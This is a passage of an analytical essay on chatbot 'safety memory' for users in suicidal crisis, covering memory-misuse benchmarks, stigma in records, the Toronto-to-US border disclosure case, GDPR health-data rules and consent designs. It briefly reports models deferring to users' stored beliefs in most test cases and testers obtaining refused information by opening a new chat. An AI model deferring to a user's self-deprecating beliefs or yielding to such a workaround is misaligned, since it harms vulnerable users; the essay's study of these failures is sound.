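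Research on autism comes closer to showing how a known diagnosis affects a model's advice. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) turned 12 documented stereotypes about autistic people into requests for advice on choosing between two options. The researchers collected 345,000 responses from six models and compared the advice given with and without a disclosure of autism. They also interviewed autistic people, who found that advice shaped by the disclosure could be supportive in some contexts but infantilizing or stereotyped in others. Ignoring a diagnosis is therefore not always best. Someone who has told a chatbot about her depression may want advice that allows for bad days but doesn't assume she can't manage a demanding job.

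A company can't check for this bias just by asking the model directly about people with mental illness. *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models can appear unbiased when questioned directly but still show bias in their writing and later decisions. A better test would examine what the model writes, such as the cover letters.

### The dog and the cover letter as tests

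Common Sense Media came close to testing whether models under-use a remembered crisis. Its testers revealed signs of suicidal thoughts in one chat with Claude, then asked in a new chat for information that Claude had refused to give them in the first, and often got it. Gaps on safety topics appeared even with memory on, but the published assessment gives no separate rates for memory on and off, so it does not show how much difference memory made. Anthropic's current default of not saving sensitive topics would presumably leave similar gaps.

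That test was easier than Thursday's request, because its second question was dangerous in itself and a cautious model might have refused it without any history. A question about rehoming a dog seems harmless without that history. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) tested 18 widely used models and found that they failed to account for risks specific to the user they were helping. Those models are now old, and OpenAI's reported gains suggest that training can help.

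*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on both errors together. It gave 18 models stored facts about a user, followed by a new request. In some cases the model should have ignored facts from an unrelated part of the user's life, and in others it needed the stored facts to answer well. The median model let irrelevant facts affect its reply in 53% of the cases where it should have ignored them. The researchers had searched for cases likely to make models fail, and counted a failure if any of three replies went wrong, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower.

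The best models differed in which error they made more often. GPT-5.2 misused irrelevant facts in 4% of cases and failed to make full use of relevant ones in 23%. Claude Opus 4.5 misused irrelevant facts in 18% and failed to make full use of relevant ones in 2%. The two kinds of error were only weakly related across all the models, so it should be possible to build a model that does well on both.

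Filtering the facts before they reach the model is a cruder solution. Pulipaka and colleagues tried passing on only facts close enough in meaning to the new request. A strict filter cut misuse of irrelevant facts from 50% to zero but raised the failure to use relevant ones from 20% to 97%. When a second language model chose the facts instead, misuse fell to 31% and the failure to use relevant facts rose from 19% to 27%. Like search over past chats, such a filter could easily drop the woman's Monday note on Thursday if it is strict, or let the note through for the cover letter if it is loose.

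The same benchmark points to another danger in remembering what people say about themselves. When the stored facts included a user's beliefs, the median model inappropriately deferred to them in about 97% of the cases designed to test this. If the woman wrote on Monday that she was a burden to her family, a chatbot should remember it, if at all, as something she felt that evening. A model that treated it as a fact about her could do harm in a later conversation that had nothing to do with suicide.

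A company could test both errors by using one note about Monday and running each of the woman's later requests many times, with the note and without it. The desired results would be:

| Request | Reply without the note | Reply with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Rehoming the dog, Thursday | Practical advice, perhaps with a light question | The same advice, plus a direct question about how she has been since Monday |
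| Cover letter, six months later | A good cover letter | An equally good letter with no trace of the crisis |

In the Thursday example, the score would be the share of replies that both help with the dog and ask about her. A reply that only gave a helpline number would fail. The company should also repeat the test with an inaccurate note, perhaps one based on mistaking a character in her short story for her. A good reply would make it easy for her to correct the error.

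For the cover letter, a reader who doesn't know which condition each letter came from should be unable to tell the two sets apart. The reader should look for a less ambitious tone as well as any mention of illness. Averages aren't enough, because if even two letters in 100 refer to "overcoming a difficult period", the woman might send one of them to an employer without noticing. Another version should have her add that she can't see herself having a future. The old note would then be relevant again, and a model trained simply to ignore it whenever she mentions work would fail.

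None of these studies reports this full comparison. Until one does, an expiry date protects the cover letter better than the model's judgment does, because a deleted note cannot affect the reply. This works only if ordinary memory has not stored a separate record of Monday.

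## Stigma, exposure and reluctance to speak

A record of Monday evening could harm the woman even if the chatbot always used it well. People who read it might treat her differently, which is stigma. It might reach people she never meant to tell, which is exposure. And if she expected a record or an intervention, she might not tell the chatbot anything. A measure that prevents one of these harms may do nothing about the others.

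### How a record changes its reader

Goddu and colleagues' 2018 experiment is the best known on stigmatizing language in medical notes. It randomly assigned medical students and doctors in training to read one of two notes, one of them biased, about a patient with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that can cause severe pain. *Words Matter*, which describes a workshop for health professionals, reports that those who read the biased note thought worse of the patient and were less likely to recommend opioid painkillers.

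Some differences in wording were small. *Beyond Words*, which recommends the two notes as a teaching exercise, points out that in one the patient arrives "with 10/10 pain" and in the other he is "stating" that he has it. The second wording may be accurate, but it makes a symptom sound like a doubtful claim. *When Words Shape Care* describes another study, in which mental health professionals judged patients' characters more harshly and recommended more punitive measures when the patients were called "substance abusers".

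A program that writes notes about a crisis could easily use wording that casts doubt on the person, too. "She said she had a date in mind" and "she claims to have a date in mind" report the same message, but a lawyer opposing her in a custody dispute would much prefer to quote the second, because "claims" suggests she may be lying.

How common such language is depends on what researchers count. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* found it in one in 40 hospital admission notes, using a short list of well-documented terms about diabetes, substance use disorder and chronic pain. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a study that found it in 43% to 59% of notes, depending on their type. Neither figure is specific to suicide.

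Careful wording can't remove the effect of the information itself. Clinicians sometimes wrongly blame a physical symptom on a patient's mental illness. *Diagnostic overshadowing*, a review of the concept, traces this error through the medical literature. For *Diagnostic Overshadowing and Other Challenges Involved in the Diagnostic Process*, Shefer, Henderson and colleagues (2014) interviewed 18 doctors and 21 nurses from four UK hospitals, who described cases in which mental illness, or something related to it, had led to a wrong diagnosis or delayed treatment. Interviews can't show how often this happens, but these clinicians were describing failures in their own departments.

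Patients report similar treatment outside medicine. In *Although I'm mentally ill*, a participant diagnosed with borderline personality disorder and cannabis abuse felt they never had a chance with the youth welfare office or the court once officials knew about the diagnoses. This is one person's impression, and the officials may have had other reasons. But youth welfare offices and courts are settings where someone might ask for the woman's records.

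A chatbot's memory can blur the difference between one bad evening and a diagnosis. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined 7,051 entries from ChatGPT's older memory system, donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They found that the system recorded questions about passing symptoms as ongoing conditions, so that a cough became a "persistent" cough. Stigmatized conditions, a category that includes mental health, appeared in roughly 2% of both conversations and memory entries, which gives little support to their argument that memory selectively keeps the more sensitive diagnoses.

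A chatbot that reads the note can be biased too, but a human reader may also have power over her job, her children or her medical care.

### The Canadian border case

In November 2013, Ellen Richardson went to Toronto's main airport to begin a cruise. US border officers, who screen passengers there before departure, refused to let her into the United States because of a mental health episode in 2012, when she had attempted suicide. She offered to have her psychiatrist speak to them, but they wanted clearance from one of three approved doctors in Toronto. She missed the cruise and did not know how the officers had learned about the episode.

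*Crossing the Line* (2014), by Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's information and privacy commissioner, found that US officials' information about suicide attempts came from the police, who often attend when someone calls 911 about an attempt. Newspapers had suspected the province's health ministry, but the minister swore an affidavit that it gave US officials no health records.

Toronto police policy was to enter every attempted or threatened suicide in a national police database run by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The RCMP had agreed to give the FBI access, and the FBI had extended that access to the US Department of Homeland Security, which includes the border officers. Information about Richardson could therefore reach a border officer without anyone having to decide whether the officer needed it.

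Cavoukian describes three other travelers. Officers stopped Lois Kamenitz in 2010 over a suicide attempt four years earlier, and she reached California four days late. Another woman said she had experienced suicidal thoughts that spring but had not attempted suicide for 20 years. Officers questioned a lawyer about a police visit earlier that month, which followed what he described as an accident. He became afraid to cross the border for work because officers might turn him back in front of clients and he would have to explain why.

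Cavoukian accepted that police should record these calls in their own files. Officers who return to the same address may need to know what happened last time. Her objection was to sharing every case automatically. Under her Mental Health Disclosure Test, police could put a suicide attempt or threat in the national database only if at least one of these conditions applied:

- The person threatened or used serious violence against others.
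- The person deliberately drew the police into the attempt.
- The person had a history of serious violence or harm to others.
- The attempt happened in police custody.

Someone who had endangered only herself, at home, would not meet any of them.

Most of the police services Cavoukian had consulted soon stopped sharing automatically, but Toronto's did not, and in June 2014 she went to court (Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, *Commissioner launches legal action to halt the indiscriminate disclosure*, 2014). Toronto changed its practice in August 2015. It still entered suicide attempts in the database but withheld them from US agencies unless they met her test. It also began reviewing entries every two years instead of five, and let people ask for removal. It reviewed its 15,180 existing entries, considering the test, each entry's age and other circumstances, and removed 9,766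 of them, nearly two thirds.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Disclosure of information about complainant's attempted suicide* (2017) upheld two complaints, one from the woman whose experience had prompted Cavoukian's investigation and one about the practice in general. It found that privacy law had not authorized the disclosures. The RCMP rejected the findings, objecting that they overlooked the duty of police to protect people "even from themselves".

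That is close to the argument for safety memory. The commissioner agreed that protecting people could sometimes justify sharing such information among police, but the border officers had used it to screen a traveler who posed no apparent threat to the public. The RCMP had already removed its old "suicidal tendencies" flag and created a new type of entry, but US agencies could still see the new entries by default, and the RCMP refused to change that.

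### Why the same note can be proper in one place and harmful in another

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who studies information technology, developed a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, which fits this case well. According to this theory, information should flow by the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Whether it does depends on who the information is about, who passes it on, who receives it, what kind of information it is and the conditions under which it is passed on. A patient expects her doctor to share her symptoms with the nurse but not with her employer.

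On this view, the Toronto police could properly tell an officer on the way to someone's home about an earlier suicide attempt. When a border officer read the same information to decide whether a traveller could catch a flight, both the recipient and the purpose had changed. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reached a similar conclusion by asking what a person would reasonably expect police to do with such information.

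The theory also explains how a chatbot can violate someone's privacy without anyone else seeing the data. If the woman confided in the chatbot for support, asking her on Thursday how she has been is arguably part of the same exchange, but mentioning her crisis in a cover letter is not, even though the same software holds the information.

Users notice when an assistant carries information from one context into another. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), an interview study, describes a man who kept separate personas in one assistant for nutrition and mental health. When he asked where to have dinner with a friend, the assistant objected that a suggestion didn't fit his diet, although he had not been asking "the diet one". Other participants liked being remembered, and one said the assistant felt as if it knew her better.

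Contextual integrity works less well where people disagree about the norms, and they often disagree about chatbots because chatbots are new. In the same interviews, participants applied the norms they use with people, but some saw the assistant as the main recipient and others saw the company behind it that way. This helped explain why some told the assistant more than they would tell a person and others told it less. Zaman and Hoque argue that people describe symptoms to a chatbot expecting the details to stay in that chat. Many people probably do expect this, but donated chat logs can't show what the users expected.

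### How a chatbot's record could reach other people

A company may deliberately let some people learn of a user's crisis, such as OpenAI's reviewers or the user's trusted contact. Human review can correct a program's mistakes, but a user who chose a chatbot because no human would be listening may feel deceived.

Lawsuits can expose users' conversations with a chatbot, even when those users are not involved in the case. In the Raine case, both sides have cited Adam's conversations with ChatGPT. In a copyright case, a federal court ordered OpenAI to give The New York Times and other publishers 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations written by people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

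Police can seek records too. US prosecutors cited a defendant's ChatGPT prompts in a criminal case over the 2025 Palisades fire in Los Angeles. No comparable case about a user's suicide risk seems to be public. The Canadian experience suggests that what happens after police obtain a record matters, as well as how they get it.

Breaches can expose conversations even when no one has requested them. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, and a title alone can be revealing. A more serious breach came to light in 2020, when a hacker who had stolen patient records from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, demanded money from individual patients and published therapists' notes.

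For many users, the most likely unwanted reader is someone at home. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 Americans who use chatbots for emotional support. Participants worried about a "snoopy spouse", relatives who knew their phone's password, and abusive partners who search devices. One participant's greatest fear was that a loved one would read the conversations after the participant died. Sophie Rottenberg's family read hers after her death, and this gave her parents some understanding of what had happened, which shows how hard it can be to say whether a disclosure is wrong.

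Advertising gives companies the clearest commercial motive to share signs of a user's crisis. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that BetterHelp, an online counseling service, had promised to keep customers' health information private but shared it with Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising. BetterHelp paid $7.8 million to settle, without admitting wrongdoing. When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that advertisers would not see conversations and ads would not appear near sensitive subjects such as mental health. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has used safety summaries for advertising.

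### Do people say less when they expect a record?

Patients often hide suicidal thoughts because they fear what a clinician will do. *When the clinician becomes the manager* cites a study of therapy clients in which 70% of those who had concealed such thoughts feared practical consequences, chiefly involuntary hospitalization. Nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller. In *I just held it to myself*, a study of suicidal thoughts during and after pregnancy, one participant played down her thoughts of self-harm because she feared being committed.

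These people feared intervention more than records, and a chatbot that only asks a question on Thursday is much less threatening than intervention. Confidentiality also matters in its own right. In *Non-disclosing youth*, about 26% of young people gave doubts about confidentiality as a reason for not telling a mental health professional about suicidal thoughts, and about 16% gave the belief that the thoughts would pass.

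People can stay quiet simply because they don't know the rules. A student in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* was not fully honest with a new counselor because they didn't know what the counselor would do or what the local reporting laws were. ChatGPT users are in a similar position because OpenAI has not published the detailed rules for its safety summaries.

Evidence about people who call crisis lines is harder to find. The Canadian case at least shows that fear of a lasting record can be reasonable, because the woman behind the federal complaint had called 911 herself.

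Experiments with chatbots give mixed results. Yang (2025), in *The Impact of Memorization Capability on User’s Privacy Disclosure Behavior*, compared health chatbots with and without memory among 84 people. Memory made participants less willing to disclose private information, mainly because they perceived more risk.

Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, had 127 people talk to a chatbot on two days, once about loneliness and once about hobbies. The chatbot introduced itself to half of them as a friendly stranger who would forget the conversation, and to the others as a companion who would remember it. Among people who discussed loneliness first, those who talked to the stranger rated their comfort at about 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.2 for those who talked to the companion.

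When hobbies came first, that difference disappeared, and people enjoyed the later conversation about loneliness more with the companion. People rated their honesty about equally high with both. The conversations typically lasted about three minutes and did not concern suicide, so the study provides little evidence about people in crisis. Still, the effect of order may matter for general-purpose chatbots, because many users first tell them about their jobs and dinners and may not mind being remembered by the time they disclose something painful.

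The strongest contrary evidence comes from real use of CareCall, a chatbot that phones socially isolated people in South Korea every week. In *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure*, Jo, Jeong and colleagues (2024) compared 66 users whose chatbot had memory with 81 whose chatbot did not. Users gave details about their health in 59.4% of calls with memory and 26.9% of calls without. Many were touched that the chatbot had remembered a bad leg or a doctor's appointment. They spoke about their health even though public officials monitored the recordings.

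The two groups were not randomly assigned, and part of the difference may reflect better questions. If a chatbot asks someone about her back pain, she will probably talk about it. The extra detail was mostly about ailments, treatment and meals, which are easier to discuss than wanting to die. Even on these easier topics, one man avoided questions about his medication by saying he was all right. He would have been happy for the chatbot to remember that he took medication, but not which medication.

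All 14 young people in *Designing Mental-Health Chatbots for Indian Adolescents* (2025) wanted a chatbot to store past conversations in some form. The researchers still recommend that it keep nothing by default and let users choose to save a conversation behind a passcode.

Disclosing more is not always good for the user. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) found that simulated users revealed more after an AI agent mentioned something it remembered about them. Removing only those mentions eliminated most of the effect. The agent stored what users revealed, which gave it more to mention next time. This could help a lonely person open up, but it could also lead her to share far more than she meant to. Declining to discuss something did not fully protect simulated users, because the system then became more likely to guess that it was sensitive.

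These studies suggest that people like being remembered when they trust the listener and the subject is fairly safe. None of them measured whether suicidal people kept quiet because a chatbot had memory, an effect that could matter more than any improvement in later replies. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people in crisis would confide in a chatbot that kept nothing. Safety notes would improve a later reply for 100 of them, but knowing about the notes would stop 40 from confiding at all, and those 40 would lose help in both the first conversation and later ones. The notes would then do more good than harm only if help in the first conversation were worth less than two and a half times the improvement in a later reply. Some of the 40 might tell a friend instead, which could be better.

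### Would a narrow, short-lived note avoid these harms?

A defender of safety memory could say that most of these examples involve records that were too broad or kept too long, and that a dated sentence about Monday that expires after a week contains much less than a police file and is kept for much less time.

A short expiry date would prevent much of this exposure. If the Toronto police had deleted their entries after 30 days, border officers would probably have found nothing about three of Cavoukian's four travelers. The lawyer would still have had trouble because his police visit was only weeks old, but a one-week limit would probably have protected him too. With that limit, a record would still be available for the woman's question on Thursday but would be deleted long before her job application.

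Keeping a record short helps less, because a note that reveals little can also leave out what a reader needs to judge the person fairly. The entry behind the federal complaint contained only a few words about her mental health and the attempt, along with details that identified her. It did not mention that she had called for help, received treatment and had no crisis since. It included an instruction to officers to confirm the information with the Toronto police before using it, but the border officers did not.

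An expiry date also controls only the copy it applies to. US officers photographed and fingerprinted Richardson, and deleting an entry in Toronto would not by itself erase what they recorded. The woman's note could expire on schedule while Monday's full conversation stayed in her chat history, where a relative with her laptop could read it. The relative would then learn little extra from the note. Safety notes could be more revealing to a company, a hacker or a court, because a store of them is a ready-made list of users who have been in crisis.

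Whether a short-lived note would keep people talking depends on whether they know its limits and believe them. Kwesi and colleagues found that the option to delete conversations or accounts most increased people's willingness to use a chatbot for emotional support. Anonymous chats had about the same effect, and a switch for turning memory off had clearly less. Participants were reacting to imagined products, but 46% of those asked about deleting conversations said they had already deleted emotional ones. About one in six participants doubted that any control would protect them, so even a well-designed note would not reassure everyone.

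Therapists face the same problem and have a partial answer. In *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation*, clinicians who treat military clients describe telling them in advance what would lead to a recommendation of hospital, and that thinking about suicide does not necessarily mean being sent there. A chatbot company could likewise tell users what triggers a note, who can read it and when it is deleted. Monday evening is a poor time to explain this for the first time, but a question on Thursday that reveals a record she didn't know about could be worse, because she might answer it honestly and then never confide in the chatbot again.

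## Consent and the legal grounds for storing a risk signal

Telling a user about safety notes is different from getting her permission to keep one. Under EU law, a company needs that permission, or one of a few narrow alternatives, before it stores information about her mental health. US rules vary by state, and some states that restrict the use of health data also require chatbot companies to look for signs of suicide risk.

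### A guess about someone's health is still health data

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), defines health data in Article 4 as personal data about physical or mental health that reveals something about a person's health status. Article 9 puts health data in a special category that a company may not process unless a listed exception applies, and storing data counts as processing it. What the woman wrote on Monday is health data. An inference from her question about the dog is harder to classify, because the question doesn't mention her health and the inference may be wrong.

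The Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted these categories broadly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), it held that a web page contained health data because it mentioned that a woman had injured her foot and was working half-time. In *OT* (2022), it held that naming someone's partner in an online declaration of interests could reveal their sexual orientation, even though readers would have to infer it. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, it held that the prohibition applies even if the information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it.

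The closest parallel to a safety note is *Case C‑21/23* (2024), which involved a pharmacist who sold medicines on an online marketplace. According to *Prescription Medicines and the GDPR*, a summary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, purchase data is health data if it allows conclusions about the health of an identifiable person. The court applied this even to medicines sold without a prescription, which a customer might be buying for someone else, because a probable connection to the customer was enough. By the same reasoning, if a novelist's draft sets off a detector, a note wrongly marking the novelist as a suicide risk is still health data.

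Article 9 also applies to the chatbot's reply on Monday, since the software can't answer her message without processing it. But by sending the message she is at least asking for a reply, whereas she hasn't asked the company to keep a note after the conversation ends. Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, a company may not use data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one. A company could reasonably argue that asking how she is on Thursday is compatible with her reason for writing on Monday. Its argument for using the message to choose advertisements would be much weaker.

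### Four exceptions, applied to Monday's note

Explicit consent is a specific, informed and express statement of agreement. The woman could give it by turning on a setting that reads, "If I say I may hurt myself, keep a short note about it for a week." She must be free to refuse without losing the rest of the product, and able to withdraw consent as easily as she gave it. OpenAI can't rely on this exception for its safety summaries while users have no way to turn them off.

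*Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* limits the exception for vital interests to people who are "physically or legally incapable of giving consent". An unconscious patient would qualify. The woman's life may be in danger, but she is awake and typing, and many people in a suicidal crisis can still make their own decisions. English law, for one, presumes that an adult can do so unless someone establishes otherwise.

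The legal commentary *Vital Interests (Article 6(1)(d) GDPR)* says the parallel ground in Article 6 is for acute individual emergencies, not routine processing. It adds that if someone able to decide refuses consent, a company generally can't use vital interests to override the refusal. Even if Monday night counted as an emergency, software that automatically writes a note about everyone it flags and keeps the notes for days looks like routine processing.

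Another exception covers substantial public interest, and preventing suicide surely qualifies. But a company can rely on this exception only if an EU or national law permits the processing and sets proportionate safeguards.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its Data Protection Act 2018 shows what such a law might contain. The Act has one condition for confidential counseling or support and another for protecting children and adults at risk. Both allow an organization to act without consent in some circumstances, for example when it cannot reasonably be expected to obtain consent. The condition on adults at risk would not obviously cover the woman, because it applies only to adults whose needs for care and support leave them unable to protect themselves. The counseling condition might fit better, but a company would have to show that a product people use for recipes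 and cover letters also provides a confidential support service.

The health-care exception covers diagnosis and treatment, and it requires someone bound by professional secrecy to carry out the processing or take responsibility for it. A clinic whose psychologists supervised a chatbot might meet this test. OpenAI took advice from psychiatrists and psychologists on its safety summaries, but advising on a system's design does not make them responsible for a patient's record.

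Explicit consent is therefore the only exception that clearly fits a consumer chatbot. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) cites vital interests for some safety work, such as teen safety alerts, and legitimate interests for much of the rest. Both are Article 6 grounds, and a company must also satisfy Article 9. The policy does not name the Article 9 exception that would allow OpenAI to store a signal of suicide risk. OpenAI may have identified one in an internal assessment, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the question.

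### The changes proposed in 2026

EU lawmakers are considering amendments to the GDPR, but the versions published so far would not help much with Monday's note. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus package, proposed in November 2025, would create an Article 9 exception for AI. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a February discussion note, explains that the exception would apply only where a company does not aim to process sensitive data but some remains in its system anyway.

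The draft that EU governments discussed in May, the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), was narrower still. It says that the exception should not cover sensitive data collected through prompts, or sensitive data that a company needs for its purpose. Both exclusions would apply to Monday's note, since she typed the information into a prompt and the note exists to record it.

White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that EU governments agreed on their negotiating position in October. The European Parliament had yet to settle its own, so the GDPR remained unamended. *AI* (2026), a statement by the privacy campaign group noyb, argues that the October text would automatically treat AI companies as having an overriding legitimate interest in using personal data. Even if that reading is right, a legitimate interest satisfies only Article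 6, and a company storing a suicide risk signal would still need an exception under Article 9.

### What Facebook did in Europe

In 2017, Facebook used software to look for signs of suicide risk in posts and live videos, including comments from friends such as "Are you OK?". The software passed worrying cases to human reviewers, who could send the user information about support or contact the emergency services. When Facebook expanded the program that November, it said it had worked with emergency services on more than 100 welfare checks in the previous month. Users could not opt out. Facebook planned to offer the program in most of the world, but not in the EU.

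In late 2020, Instagram, which Facebook also owned, brought part of the technology to the EU. The software could find posts there about suicide and self-harm and hide or remove them. It did not send them to reviewers who could arrange help, such as an in-person visit, as it did elsewhere, because the company was discussing that step with its European regulator.

This precedent shows how one cautious company assessed its legal risk. It doesn't establish what the law permits, because Facebook never tested the question in court. Facebook's software responded to a post soon after someone wrote it, whereas a safety note stores information for a later conversation that may never happen. If Facebook's lawyers doubted that they could justify an immediate response to an emergency, a stored note would seem harder to justify. But a chatbot can ask the user directly for consent much more easily than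 software scanning a public feed.

### Health data in the United States

The main US health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to health insurers, most health-care providers and the companies that handle data for them. If a hospital gave the woman a chatbot to use after discharge, HIPAA would probably cover what she wrote on Monday. It usually doesn't cover the same words in an ordinary consumer account, although many Americans assume that federal law protects whatever they say about their health. The Federal Trade Commission can still act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, as it did with BetterHelp.

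Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers information about a consumer's past, present or future mental health, including conclusions that an algorithm draws from data that isn't about health. The act defines collecting data to include inferring and retaining it. A company may collect the data only with the consumer's opt-in consent for a specified purpose, or if it needs the data to provide something the consumer has requested. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

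A company could argue that the woman requested a chatbot that gives sensible replies, and that the chatbot can't do so on Thursday without the note. She could answer that she requested help with a dog. The act has exceptions, such as for security and fraud, but it appears to have none for protecting the consumer's life. Several broader state privacy laws do have one.

Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy*, written for residents of Washington and states with similar laws, covers data that could be used to infer someone's health. Under the policy, Anthropic "may seek" consent for certain uses, and users may be entitled to withdraw it. Its listed purposes include connecting health apps and investigating abuse, but not remembering a crisis for the user's own safety. This omission is consistent with Anthropic having no documented safety memory.

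### Do chatbot laws require memory?

These privacy laws give companies reasons to keep less data. But Hanson, writing for the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data policy, reports that nearly a dozen states have recently required operators of "companion chatbots" to detect signs of suicide or self-harm and refer users to crisis services.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is a typical example. Operators must have and publish a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made, without personal information about users. A chatbot that showed the woman a helpline number on Monday would have made the required referral, whether or not it remembered her on Thursday.

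The California law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, so adding memory to a product may make the law more likely to apply. But the law doesn't require the company to use that memory for safety.

Oregon's SB 1546 offers a somewhat better argument for a duty to remember. Hanson notes that it extends detection to self-harm "intent", which software may have to infer from indirect signs. Thursday's question indicates possible intent only when read with Monday's message. Connecticut's SB 5 could also support such a duty, because it will require operators to use "clinical best practices and expertise" when responding to suicidal users, and good clinical practice includes follow-up. Both arguments stretch the wording, and no state appears to require a chatbot to carry a risk signal from one conversation to another.

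Hanson argues that the safety and privacy laws conflict, because detecting risk well requires operators to analyze conversations closely and retain sensitive data. Washington and Connecticut protect inferences about mental health as health data. Vermont's H 814 requires consent that users can revoke, so people who use chatbots for mental health support could withdraw data that developers need to train better detectors. Removing names and other identifiers from clinical text may make it less useful for training, but keeping more context makes its author easier to identify.

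The conflict is real for training but smaller for the duties themselves. A program can examine a conversation, show a crisis number and add one to a monthly total without storing anything about the individual. Companies may want to keep more to check for errors or defend themselves in court, but those purposes are different from replying well in a later conversation. Hanson recommends that lawmakers clarify how operators can protect users without breaking privacy law. It would help to have separate rules for what a company may analyze during a conversation and what it may keep afterwards.

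### Four forms of consent

The law leaves companies a good deal of choice about how to ask, especially in the United States. A company could use any of four arrangements for safety notes:

| Arrangement | If she has never opened the settings | If she wants the note gone on Monday night |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | No note | She withdraws consent |
| Opt-out | A note | She turns notes off |
| Notice without choice | A note | It stays until it expires |
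| Choice made in advance | No note, unless the company asked her earlier | It depends on what she chose |

The default setting matters because most people never change it. Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* observes that parental controls do not help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. Most people would probably not use an opt-in switch for safety notes several menus deep, either. An opt-out switch would cover far more users, but many would never learn that they had agreed to the notes.

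A company could also ask every user whether it may store risk signals, with no default answer. In Johnson and Goldstein's online experiment on organ donation (*Science*, 2003), 42% of participants chose to be donors when they had to opt in, 82% remained donors when they had to opt out, and 79% agreed when they had to choose without a default. People may feel differently about records of suicide risk, but the result suggests low take-up of an opt-in setting is poor evidence that people don't want it. A chatbot could ask users when they first turn on memory, long before most of them have a crisis.

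### Deciding while well

Psychiatric advance directives record choices of this kind. Someone who is well sets out the treatment they want or refuse in a later crisis, and may name a person to make decisions for them. A directive contains instructions for other people, whereas a safety plan mainly helps the person act for themselves.

Many patients want a directive, but few write one without help. In a 2006 study, Swanson and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 psychiatric outpatients in five US cities. Depending on the city, 4% to 13% had a directive, and 66% to 77% said they would want one if someone helped them. In a randomized trial the same team published that year, 61% of patients offered a session with a trained facilitator completed a directive or named a decision-maker, compared with 3% of the others.

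Evidence that directives change what happens in a crisis is more mixed. In a French trial reported by Tinland and colleagues in 2022, peer workers, who had lived with mental illness themselves, helped patients write directives. Over the following year, 27% of these patients had a compulsory hospital admission, compared with 40% of those who received usual care. An earlier English trial by Thornicroft and colleagues tested joint crisis plans, which patients agree with their clinicians. It found almost no difference, with compulsory admission rates of 18% with the plans and 20% without them. Many clinicians in that trial had not taken part in the planning as intended.

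These trials concern hospital treatment, and most participants had serious conditions such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, so they don't show that a chatbot would do better if users made an advance choice about its notes. They suggest that giving people a blank form isn't enough, and that a directive works only if the people responsible for following it do so. A chatbot has an advantage here because software can check the user's instructions every time, though a model may still apply them badly.

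A directive for a chatbot could be short: "If I say I may end my life, keep a note for two weeks and ask me about it directly. Don't contact my mother." As well as asking the chatbot to look out for a particular warning sign, this gives it permission to keep a record and limits how the record is used. A user could write the directive after a crisis, perhaps while recovering. It can't help with the first crisis unless someone has asked the user to write one beforehand.

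### Asking on Monday night

If nobody has asked a user for consent beforehand, the opt-in request would reach her while she is talking about ending her life. She might accept just to get rid of the message, or refuse because she is ashamed, and neither answer would be strong evidence of what she would want a week later. Suicidal desire can also ease within hours, so she might answer differently the next morning.

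But the company can't easily wait until the next morning to ask her about a note, because it would have to store a reminder to ask. A provisional note lasting a day would be a small intrusion, and many US states would probably allow it. In the EU it would have the same legal problem as a longer-lasting note, because Article 9 has no exception for data that a company keeps briefly while it seeks consent.

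Asking near the end of Monday's conversation, once the chatbot has dealt with the immediate danger, is probably the least bad option. The question should cover only this note, not all sensitive topics. By asking "Would you like me to remember this for a few days, so that I can ask how you're doing?", the chatbot seeks consent and also offers some support. If she says no, it can still answer Thursday's question with practical advice and lightly ask how things are.

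### Changing one's mind in a crisis

Suppose she agreed to notes months ago, and at one o'clock on Tuesday morning she tries to turn them off. The software can't reliably tell whether she is in greater danger and wants nothing to interfere with her plan, or has noticed that her partner is reading her phone.

Some people would want their earlier decision to prevail. Gergel and colleagues (2021) surveyed 565 people with bipolar disorder about self-binding directives, in which someone asks in advance for treatment even if they refuse it when unwell. Eighty-two percent supported the idea, mostly because their thinking becomes distorted during an episode. Dutch law allows such directives for compulsory treatment, supervised by doctors and a court.

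A chatbot company has no doctor or judge to decide whether the woman has lost the ability to make the choice. Under the GDPR, she can't give up the right to withdraw consent, even if she firmly wanted to when she was well. Outside the EU, a company could let users choose in advance to have a 24-hour delay before turning off notes takes effect, which is longer than a typical peak of suicidal desire. The delay would need an exception for users who are hiding the notes from someone at home, perhaps by removing them from the screen immediately.

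### A user who is 15

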